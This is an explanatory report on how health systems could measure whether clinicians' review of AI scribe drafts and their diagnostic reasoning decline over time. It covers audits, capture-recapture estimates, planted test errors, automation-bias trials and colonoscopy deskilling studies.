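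Counting the errors left in signed notes is more useful, because those are the errors that can harm patients. But better drafts can lower this number even if clinicians become less vigilant, so a hospital that wants to measure vigilance also has to know how many errors were in the drafts.

### Edits over months of use

Few studies have tracked whether clinicians' edits change as clinicians gain experience. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found none that studied effects on clinicians' thinking over time. Guo's team did not measure trends in its 200 notes either, and suggests that larger studies do so.

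The Capio study compared each user's first two months with the rest of the study period, and editing time did not fall significantly. But the main analysis left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, so it can't show whether clinicians left more drafts unedited as they got used to the scribe.

A steady editing time doesn't rule out a decline in detection either. The researchers didn't assess accuracy, so clinicians could have kept polishing the wording while checking fewer facts. A decline in the first few days would be hard to see because those days fall within the two months used for comparison. The scribe also requires a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the record, which may make review habits more stable than elsewhere.

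Sanmark and colleagues also point out that a note with no recorded edits may not have entered the record unchanged, because the clinician may have edited it later in the record system or discarded it. Some of the researchers worked for the scribe's supplier or for Capio, but the person who did the statistical analysis had no ties to the supplier.

No published study appears to have tracked whether clinicians miss a larger or smaller share of errors the longer they use a scribe. Capio's data show how a health system could group notes by how long each clinician has used the scribe, rather than by calendar month. It could then audit a sample from each group for missed errors.

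### Auditing the draft, the recording and the signed note

An audit of the whole process needs the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visit. Zhou and colleagues did this for dictated notes when they counted the errors before and after each reviewer. For AI scribes, a health system could proceed as follows:

1. Software randomly selects visits and keeps their recordings, with the patients' permission.
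2. An auditor who hasn't seen the signed note listens to the recording and marks the errors in the draft, using written definitions.
3. The auditor opens the signed note and records whether the clinician corrected each error, left it or replaced it with another.
4. The auditor looks for new errors that the clinician introduced.

The auditor should mark errors in the draft before seeing the clinician's edits, because those edits may influence what the auditor considers an error. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports a similar effect on a language model in a diagnostic trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A human auditor may be less easily influenced, but marking the draft first adds no work.

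This kind of audit shows which errors clinicians corrected, but not whether they noticed the ones that remain. A brief interview about a few of the remaining errors would show this, if held soon after signing. The auditor also can't hear a silent examination, so checking those parts of the note still requires the clinician's own account.

The number of notes to audit depends on how common errors are. The trial calculation gave about 160 errors per group as the number needed to distinguish a 70% detection rate from a 55% one, before allowing for differences between clinicians. The Davis physicians reported 142 errors in 356 drafts, so at that rate a hospital would need about 400 notes in each period it compared. If it counted only errors that scored 4 or 5, it would need about 2,500. At 15 minutes per recording, listening alone would take about 100 hours for the smaller audit and 620 for the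 larger. An auditor would probably find errors that the Davis physicians missed, which would reduce the number of notes needed but not the time spent on each.

Auditors also need recordings. Capio's scribe processes the audio as people speak and doesn't store it, so an auditor there would have to work from a transcript and couldn't detect most of the words the software misheard.

Ekstrom proposes auditing the software in stages, checking first how well it recognizes speech in each language, accent and dialect, then whether it identifies the right speaker, and finally what it leaves out of the note. For example, this could show whether signed notes from interpreted visits have more errors because the drafts are worse or because clinicians miss more of the errors in them.

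### Estimating the errors nobody found

Auditors miss errors too, but comparing the errors two auditors find can show roughly how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a clinician finds 18 errors in a batch of drafts, an auditor independently finds 24 errors in the same drafts, and 12 errors are on both lists. The clinician found 12 of the auditor's 24 errors, or half. If she was equally likely to find the errors that the auditor missed, her 18 errors are half of the total:

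total errors = 18 × 24 ÷ 12 = 36

| | Auditor found it | Auditor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician found it | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Clinician missed it | 12 | 6 (estimated) | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Together they found 30 different errors, so about six others went unnoticed. Someone has to check the six errors that only the clinician found against the recording, because an edit made for style would otherwise count as a correction.

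The result is imprecise because it is based on so few errors. Finding 12 of 24 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 29% to 71%, so the estimate is more useful for assessing a whole department than for judging one doctor.

It also assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find than the errors the first reviewer caught. This is doubtful, since a subtle omission is hard for anyone to notice. Suppose the drafts also contain 24 omissions that neither reviewer could notice. The two reviewers would still find 18 and 24 errors, with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 36. But the drafts would contain 60 errors, and the clinician would have found only 30% of them.

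Reviewers often fail on the same cases even when they work separately. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program were run through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than expected by chance. They also note that cancers that are hard for radiologists to see on mammograms are also hard for AI.

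The estimate can also be too high. A clinician remembers what she saw and did, while an auditor hears exactly what people said, so each may find errors that the other can't. If nine errors were on both lists instead of 12, the formula would give an estimate of 48 errors. A hospital can reduce this problem by separately analysing errors about examinations that nobody described aloud.

A simpler approach is to report the share of auditor-found errors that the clinician also caught, without claiming that it applies to every error. This share can still be used to track a decline in clinicians' error detection if the auditors, their methods and the mix of errors stay the same. But if an upgrade to the AI removes the obvious errors, the share could fall just because the remaining ones are harder to catch.

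### Language models as auditors

A language model could check every note for far less than a human auditor would cost. Stanford researchers tested one on AI-drafted replies to patients (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*). The model received the patient's message, the draft and some information from the patient's record. An enhanced version also received up to five similar messages with the replies clinicians had sent.

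A physician labelled the errors in 100 drafts for comparison. When the model had to identify the specific type of error, the basic version caught 29% of the labelled errors and the enhanced version caught 58%. But 56% of the enhanced version's flags didn't match any labelled error. Some of these flags may have marked real errors, since only one physician labelled each draft. The checker could also learn from past replies to accept mistakes that clinicians at that hospital regularly make.

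False flags would make clinicians seem less vigilant than they are. The enhanced version made 134 flags, of which 59 matched the physician's labels. Suppose clinicians correct 60% of those 59 errors and leave the other 75 passages alone. A hospital that treated every flag as an error would conclude that they had corrected only 26%. If a later version made fewer false flags, the clinicians would seem more vigilant even if they reviewed notes the same way.

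A checker that compares a visit note with the scribe's transcript inherits the transcript's errors. If the speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the note will match the transcript and both will be wrong. The checker therefore needs the original audio and preferably a different speech-recognition system. Even with a good transcript, the best configurations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught little more than a third of the planted omissions.

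A language model is therefore more useful for choosing which notes a person should audit than for calculating the detection rate. The auditors should check a random sample of unflagged notes as well, to see what the model misses. The hospital should keep the same version of the model throughout a comparison, or run the old and new versions on the same notes, so that it can tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or the clinicians.

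### Planting errors in live work

Planting errors in clinicians' daily work would avoid most of these problems, because the health system would know exactly what there was to find. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software notifies screeners whenever they report or miss one of these planted images. Managers can see how many each screener catches during ordinary work.

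Evans and colleagues inserted extra mammograms into radiologists' normal work, which shows that test cases can be planted in routine medical practice. For AI scribes, researchers could add an error to an occasional draft before the clinician opens it. A doctor with 20 visits a day sees about 400 drafts over 20 working days. If one draft in 50 contained a planted error, she would see eight a month, as many as each clinician would see in the trial design with 34 clinicians per group. She would also be reviewing notes from her own visits under real time pressure, which is very hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

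The airport method could prevent the decline that the hospital hopes to measure, because immediate feedback on planted errors also trains clinicians. Delaying the feedback wouldn't be safe, because the clinician needs to know about a planted error before she signs the note.

### Safeguards, and the case against

The most important safeguard is to remove every planted error before the note enters the record. When the clinician tries to sign, the software should stop her, show her the planted error, restore the original text and prompt her to reread the passage. She needs to reread it because restoring the text doesn't correct anything she wrote based on the error. For example, if the software changed 10 mg to 20 mg and she then added "dose doubled today", her sentence would still be wrong.

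Until the software removes the planted error, it must also keep the draft from reaching prescriptions, referrals, billing codes, other AI tools, colleagues and the patient. In some clinics, staff copy text from the scribe into the record by hand, and the software can't retrieve a false sentence once someone has pasted it elsewhere. A health system should therefore plant errors only where it controls the whole path from draft to signature. The software should restore the original automatically if it loses its connection or the clinician leaves the note unsigned.

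Clinicians should agree in advance to receive planted errors, and an ethics committee should review the plan. Patients should know that the clinic tests its drafts this way and be able to refuse. Managers shouldn't use the scores to punish individual clinicians, partly because eight errors a month are too few to judge anyone fairly. The team should exclude urgent cases and avoid errors that could cause immediate harm, such as a missing allergy, although this leaves out some of the errors that matter most.

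Even a very reliable safeguard would sometimes fail. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each receive eight planted errors a month and miss 40% of them. The software would have to remove 38,400 missed errors a year. If it failed once in 1,000 times, about 38 false statements would enter patients' records each year. Another doctor may treat a patient on the basis of one of these statements, a risk that doesn't arise with an artificial gun, which exists only on the screener's monitor.

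A doctor may remember a planted error even after it has been removed from the note. If she reads that a patient's lungs were clear, she may still remember it that way the next week, even though the software has flagged it as false. She may also doubt that the errors she finds are real. If she assumes that a strange dose is another test, she might not report a real fault to the supplier.

A health system can test clinicians' review without adding errors to real patients' drafts. It can give a clinician a separate copy of the draft from a visit she has just finished, with an error planted in it, and ask her to review the copy before she opens the real draft. The copy never connects to the patient's record, and she still remembers the visit. She may read it more carefully than usual because she knows it is a test, but an audit of her ordinary notes can show how large that difference is. Supporters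 of live testing could argue that real drafts already contain errors, and that a few more would be worth the risk if they revealed a dangerous decline in review. But planting errors in real drafts would be hard to justify until a health system has tried both the separate copies and the audit.

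## Measuring the effect on diagnostic reasoning

A clinician can correct every fact in a draft and still sign a note that gives the wrong impression of the patient's illness. Suppose a draft mentions breathlessness in the last line of the history, after a long account of a sore knee, and its assessment covers only the knee. Every statement is true, but a colleague who reads the note will probably think the breathlessness was trivial. Raka and colleagues call the skill of catching such problems "clinical reconciliation" and treat it separately from error detection. They point out that the order of the findings alone can suggest a line of reasoning the clinician never followed.

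The draft can also change what the clinician thinks. If it names a diagnosis, she may check the facts around that diagnosis without asking whether it is right. A detection score would not measure this effect if someone mentioned the diagnosis during the visit, because the draft would match the recording.

The nearest experiments tested physicians who received diagnostic advice from a chatbot, some of it deliberately wrong.

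### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues' registered trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and was published in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

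Three physicians scored each participant's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

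These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores was about 28 points in the cases with wrong advice. It was probably larger among the physicians who looked at the advice.

The trial doesn't show how much worse physicians did than they would have done alone, because it had no group without ChatGPT. Suppose physicians would diagnose 75% of these cases correctly alone, 90% with good advice, and 60% with bad advice. Only half of the 30-point gap would then come from being misled, and the other half from missing out on good advice.

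*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial can't show whether the AI course helped, since every participant had taken it. The same review describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. Some of the effect in Pakistan may therefore reflect how doctors respond to advice from any source.

### A warning beside the advice

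A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Its 72 physicians, also trained in AI, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong on three cases for everyone. As a "nudge", one group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for the advice, based on the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the nudge (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

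The physicians may have thought harder about cases with a poor rating, or they may have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. If they trusted the light, a wrong green light would mislead them just as ChatGPT's errors did. Researchers could find out by giving some of the wrong advice a green light and seeing how many physicians still reject it. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which part helped.

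A scribe could use similar colours to mark doubtful sentences in a draft. This would do little to help clinicians notice omissions, because missing information has no sentence to mark.

Neither trial measured note review. A written case contains the facts, so a physician who doubts the advice can reread them. A doctor reviewing a draft relies mostly on her memory of the visit, and if the draft leaves out a symptom, the remaining facts may all support the wrong diagnosis. She is also about to sign the scribe's draft, whereas the physicians in the trials could ignore ChatGPT. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of consultations as they unfold.

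The two trials also can't show a decline, because neither tested the same physicians again after months of good advice.

### Students who wrote their own notes first

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) used AI scribe notes in a study at Yale. In May 2025, all 104 first-year medical students took a clinical exam with actors as patients and wrote a note on one of the visits. Of these students, 47 volunteered to continue with the study. After submitting their own note, they received an AI scribe's note on the same visit and wrote a "hybrid" note, using as much or as little of the AI note as they wanted. Trained fourth-year students scored ten elements of both of each student's notes from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which.

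Most scores barely changed. The average for the history of the present illness went from 87.5 to 87.8, and the average for the assessment went from 79.3 to 78.7. The researchers concluded that the AI notes did not harm the students' clinical reasoning.

The exception was the "chief complaint", a short statement of why the patient came. Its average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6, with fully acceptable entries dropping from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rising from 3 to 7. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, which the scribe included in that section in only 8 of its 47 notes. Some students had probably recorded the duration and then removed it to match the shorter AI version. If the ten elements vary independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would change this much by luck, but the scribe's frequent omission of the duration makes a real effect more likely.

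The finding of no harm has other limits. The students' own notes were already close to full marks, and scores depended mainly on how complete and well organised a note was. Nobody planted errors or a wrong diagnosis in the AI notes. The hybrid notes scored higher than the originals for 9 of the 12 weakest students and lower for 8 students in the top quarter. Some of this would happen by chance, because people with an unusually low or high first score tend to score closer to the average the second time.

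The students also formed their own judgement before they saw the AI text, a safeguard that psychologists call cognitive forcing. A student can spot a missing symptom by comparing her own note with the AI version, but a doctor who starts from the draft has nothing to compare it with. The researchers suggest that this order may explain why the AI notes had so little effect.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI suggestion before making up their own minds were more likely to defer to it. The Yale study had no group that saw the AI note first, so it can't show how much writing their own notes first protected the students from deferring to the AI.

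A study of note review could test this directly. After each visit, half of the clinicians, chosen at random, would write down the most likely diagnosis and the two or three findings that matter most before opening the draft. The others would open it immediately. Researchers could then compare how often each group signs drafts with a wrong diagnosis. In the first group, they could also see who changed their diagnosis after reading the draft. For example, a clinician who wrote "angina" but signed a note that said "reflux" probably changed her mind because of the draft. Only the second group's results would reflect ordinary practice, because writing down a diagnosis first is itself a safeguard.

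### What the measures score

The simplest measure is diagnostic accuracy, or whether the clinician's first-choice diagnosis matches the known one. It is easy to score if researchers wrote the case, but a clinician who guessed correctly scores the same as one who reasoned well.

Structured reflection measures more of a physician's reasoning than the final diagnosis alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) asked 50 US physicians to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned a point. Supporting findings, opposing findings and next steps earned two points if completely correct and one if partly correct. A wrong diagnosis earned no point, but physicians could still earn points for sound reasoning about it.

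The Revised-IDEA score (R-IDEA) measures reasoning in the note itself. Schaye, Miller and colleagues developed it using hospital admission notes by doctors in training (*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, 2021). It gives up to four points for the summary of the patient's problem and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the likeliest one and the explanation of the alternatives. A score of at least 6 out of 10 counts as high quality, and 53% of the study's 252 notes reached it.

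| Measure | What it scores | Reported reliability | Weakness in note review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Whether the first-choice diagnosis is right | Depends on how clear the answer is | Doesn't show how the clinician got there |
| Structured reflection | Diagnoses, findings for and against, next steps | Agreement between graders 0.66; consistency between parts 0.64 | Makes clinicians reflect more than usual |
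| R-IDEA | Reasoning written in the assessment | Agreement between raters 0.84; consistency between parts 0.53 | Ignores whether the reasoning is correct; credits the draft's wording |
| Rationale for each edit | Why the clinician changed the draft | Not yet tested | Doesn't cover what the clinician left alone |
| Notes without AI | Reasoning and writing without a draft | Depends on the scoring system | Doesn't test how well the clinician reviews drafts |

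Agreement measures whether two raters would give the same answer a similar score. Consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures whether people who do well on one part of the measure also do well on the others. R-IDEA's consistency is modest (0.53), partly because summarising a problem and justifying a diagnosis are different skills. It rises to 0.69 without the summary, so researchers should report the summary score separately.

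A more serious problem with using R-IDEA on AI drafts is that a reviewer who signs a well-argued draft without reading it gets the draft's score. Researchers should therefore score both the draft and the signed note, or leave the draft's assessment section blank and ask the reviewer to write it. The raters who developed R-IDEA also had no access to the patients' full records, so they scored whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was right. Researchers studying note reviewers need to score correctness separately.

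Scoring notes with software would save time but lose some detail. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* combined R-IDEA's two explanation scores into one because the available models had trouble distinguishing explanations of the leading diagnosis from explanations of the alternatives. A combined score can't show whether a reviewer explained why she rejected the draft's diagnosis.

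Asking reviewers to explain each edit would help separate corrections from changes of style. Raka and colleagues propose this for notes that have the right facts but the wrong emphasis. They would score the explanations with a marking guide and compare the edited note with a reference version. But this misses reviewers who accept a wrong diagnosis, because they make no edit to explain. Researchers could also ask reviewers why they kept a diagnosis, as long as they ask when the diagnosis is correct too, so that the question doesn't reveal the error.

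Another reason the test needs plenty of drafts with the right diagnosis is that a reviewer who always overrules the draft would do well on the wrong ones, just as a reviewer who flags every note catches every error. Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it (76% and 74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

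### Two reviewers of one draft

In an invented test case, a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure tells a doctor that he has had chest tightness on and off for three weeks, sometimes after a heavy meal. The doctor says it might be acid reflux. Later, the patient mentions that the tightness also comes on when he walks uphill and goes away when he rests, which suggests angina (chest pain from too little blood reaching the heart muscle). The recording ends before the doctor settles on a diagnosis.

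The scribe's draft leaves out that the tightness comes on with walking and eases with rest. It also gives the wrong dose of the patient's blood-pressure tablet and describes an abdominal examination that never happened. The assessment reads: "58-year-old man with three weeks of chest tightness, probably acid reflux, as it follows heavy meals. Start omeprazole."

Two reviewers watch the recording and correct the draft. The first catches all three errors and adds the walking to the history, but she leaves the assessment unchanged. The second corrects only the dose, then rewrites the assessment: "58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and three weeks of intermittent chest tightness. Angina most likely, given his smoking and blood pressure. Reflux less likely, though it can follow heavy meals. ECG today and urgent referral."

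| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Noticed the missing symptom | Yes | No |
| R-IDEA: summary (of 4) | 2 | 4 |
| R-IDEA: possible diagnoses (of 2) | 0 | 2 |
| R-IDEA: likeliest diagnosis explained (of 2) | 1 | 2 |
| R-IDEA: alternatives explained (of 2) | 0 | 1 |
| R-IDEA: total (of 10) | 3 | 9 |
| First-choice diagnosis | Wrong | Right |

The first reviewer's summary gets two points because it includes the main complaint and its duration but no risk factors or precise description such as "intermittent". All of her R-IDEA points come from the scribe's wording. A study that measured only detection would rate her as the better reviewer, although she sends a patient with possible heart disease home with a stomach drug. The second reviewer refers his patient for the right test, but his note still lacks the best evidence for angina, so a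 colleague who reads it might cancel the referral.

Averaging the share of errors caught with the R-IDEA percentage would hide the difference, because the first reviewer would get 65% and the second about 62%.

The second reviewer may have remembered the walking and reasoned from it without noticing that the draft left it out. A structured-reflection form, filled in after he signs the note, would help show whether he did. If he lists the walking as evidence for angina, he remembered the visit but didn't check the draft's history against his memory. If he doesn't list it, he probably forgot the walking and reached the diagnosis from the risk factors. The transcript would help him in either case, but a reminder to check the history would help only if he still remembered the walking.

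R-IDEA could also mislead in the other direction. The first reviewer could have written a full and well-organised argument for reflux, with angina as a less likely alternative, and also scored 9.

### What happens without the AI

Deskilling needs a different test, because a doctor can become worse at reasoning without AI while the drafts keep her notes looking good. Raka and colleagues recommend that trainees regularly write "AI-off" notes throughout their training. An instructor would score each note and track the results over time. These notes would also show whether trainees have picked up the AI scribe's faults, which Raka and colleagues call "mis-skilling". The Yale students, for example, might start to omit the duration of symptoms from notes they write alone.

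*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

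The study was not randomised and had no comparison group without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or that detection may have changed with the season or for other reasons. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards,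 but the last figure was not clearly different from the first after adjustment for the patients' characteristics.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using the software for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking it away, and suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

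Other studies are also evidence against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite one in which detection without AI stayed steady for three years after the software was introduced, though the doctors could have been improving for other reasons during that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later did better in independent colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

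AI-assisted colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI scribes. Colonoscopy software marks spots on an image while the doctor searches it too, so she keeps practising that skill. A scribe takes over the writing, including much of the sorting and summarising that helps a doctor think through a case, so any loss of skill could be greater. However, many clinicians who use a scribe still write some notes themselves, and they still question and examine every patient, which could limit the loss.

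The colonoscopy studies also measured how doctors perform without the AI. The equivalent test for an AI scribe is to have clinicians write notes without a draft. A clinician could get worse at writing notes while remaining good at catching errors in drafts, so a study of AI scribes should test both skills in the same clinicians.

A study could also combine the Polish and Norwegian designs by testing clinicians on notes they write unaided, first while they use the scribe for other visits and again after several weeks without it. If their reasoning is worse only while they use the scribe, they have probably come to rely on the draft. If it is still worse after the break, lost skill is more likely, although writing their own notes during the break is practice and could restore some of that skill. The tests are also practice, so clinicians tested weekly may never show the decline that those tested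 twice a year would. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning clinicians to the two schedules and comparing the groups on the same final test.
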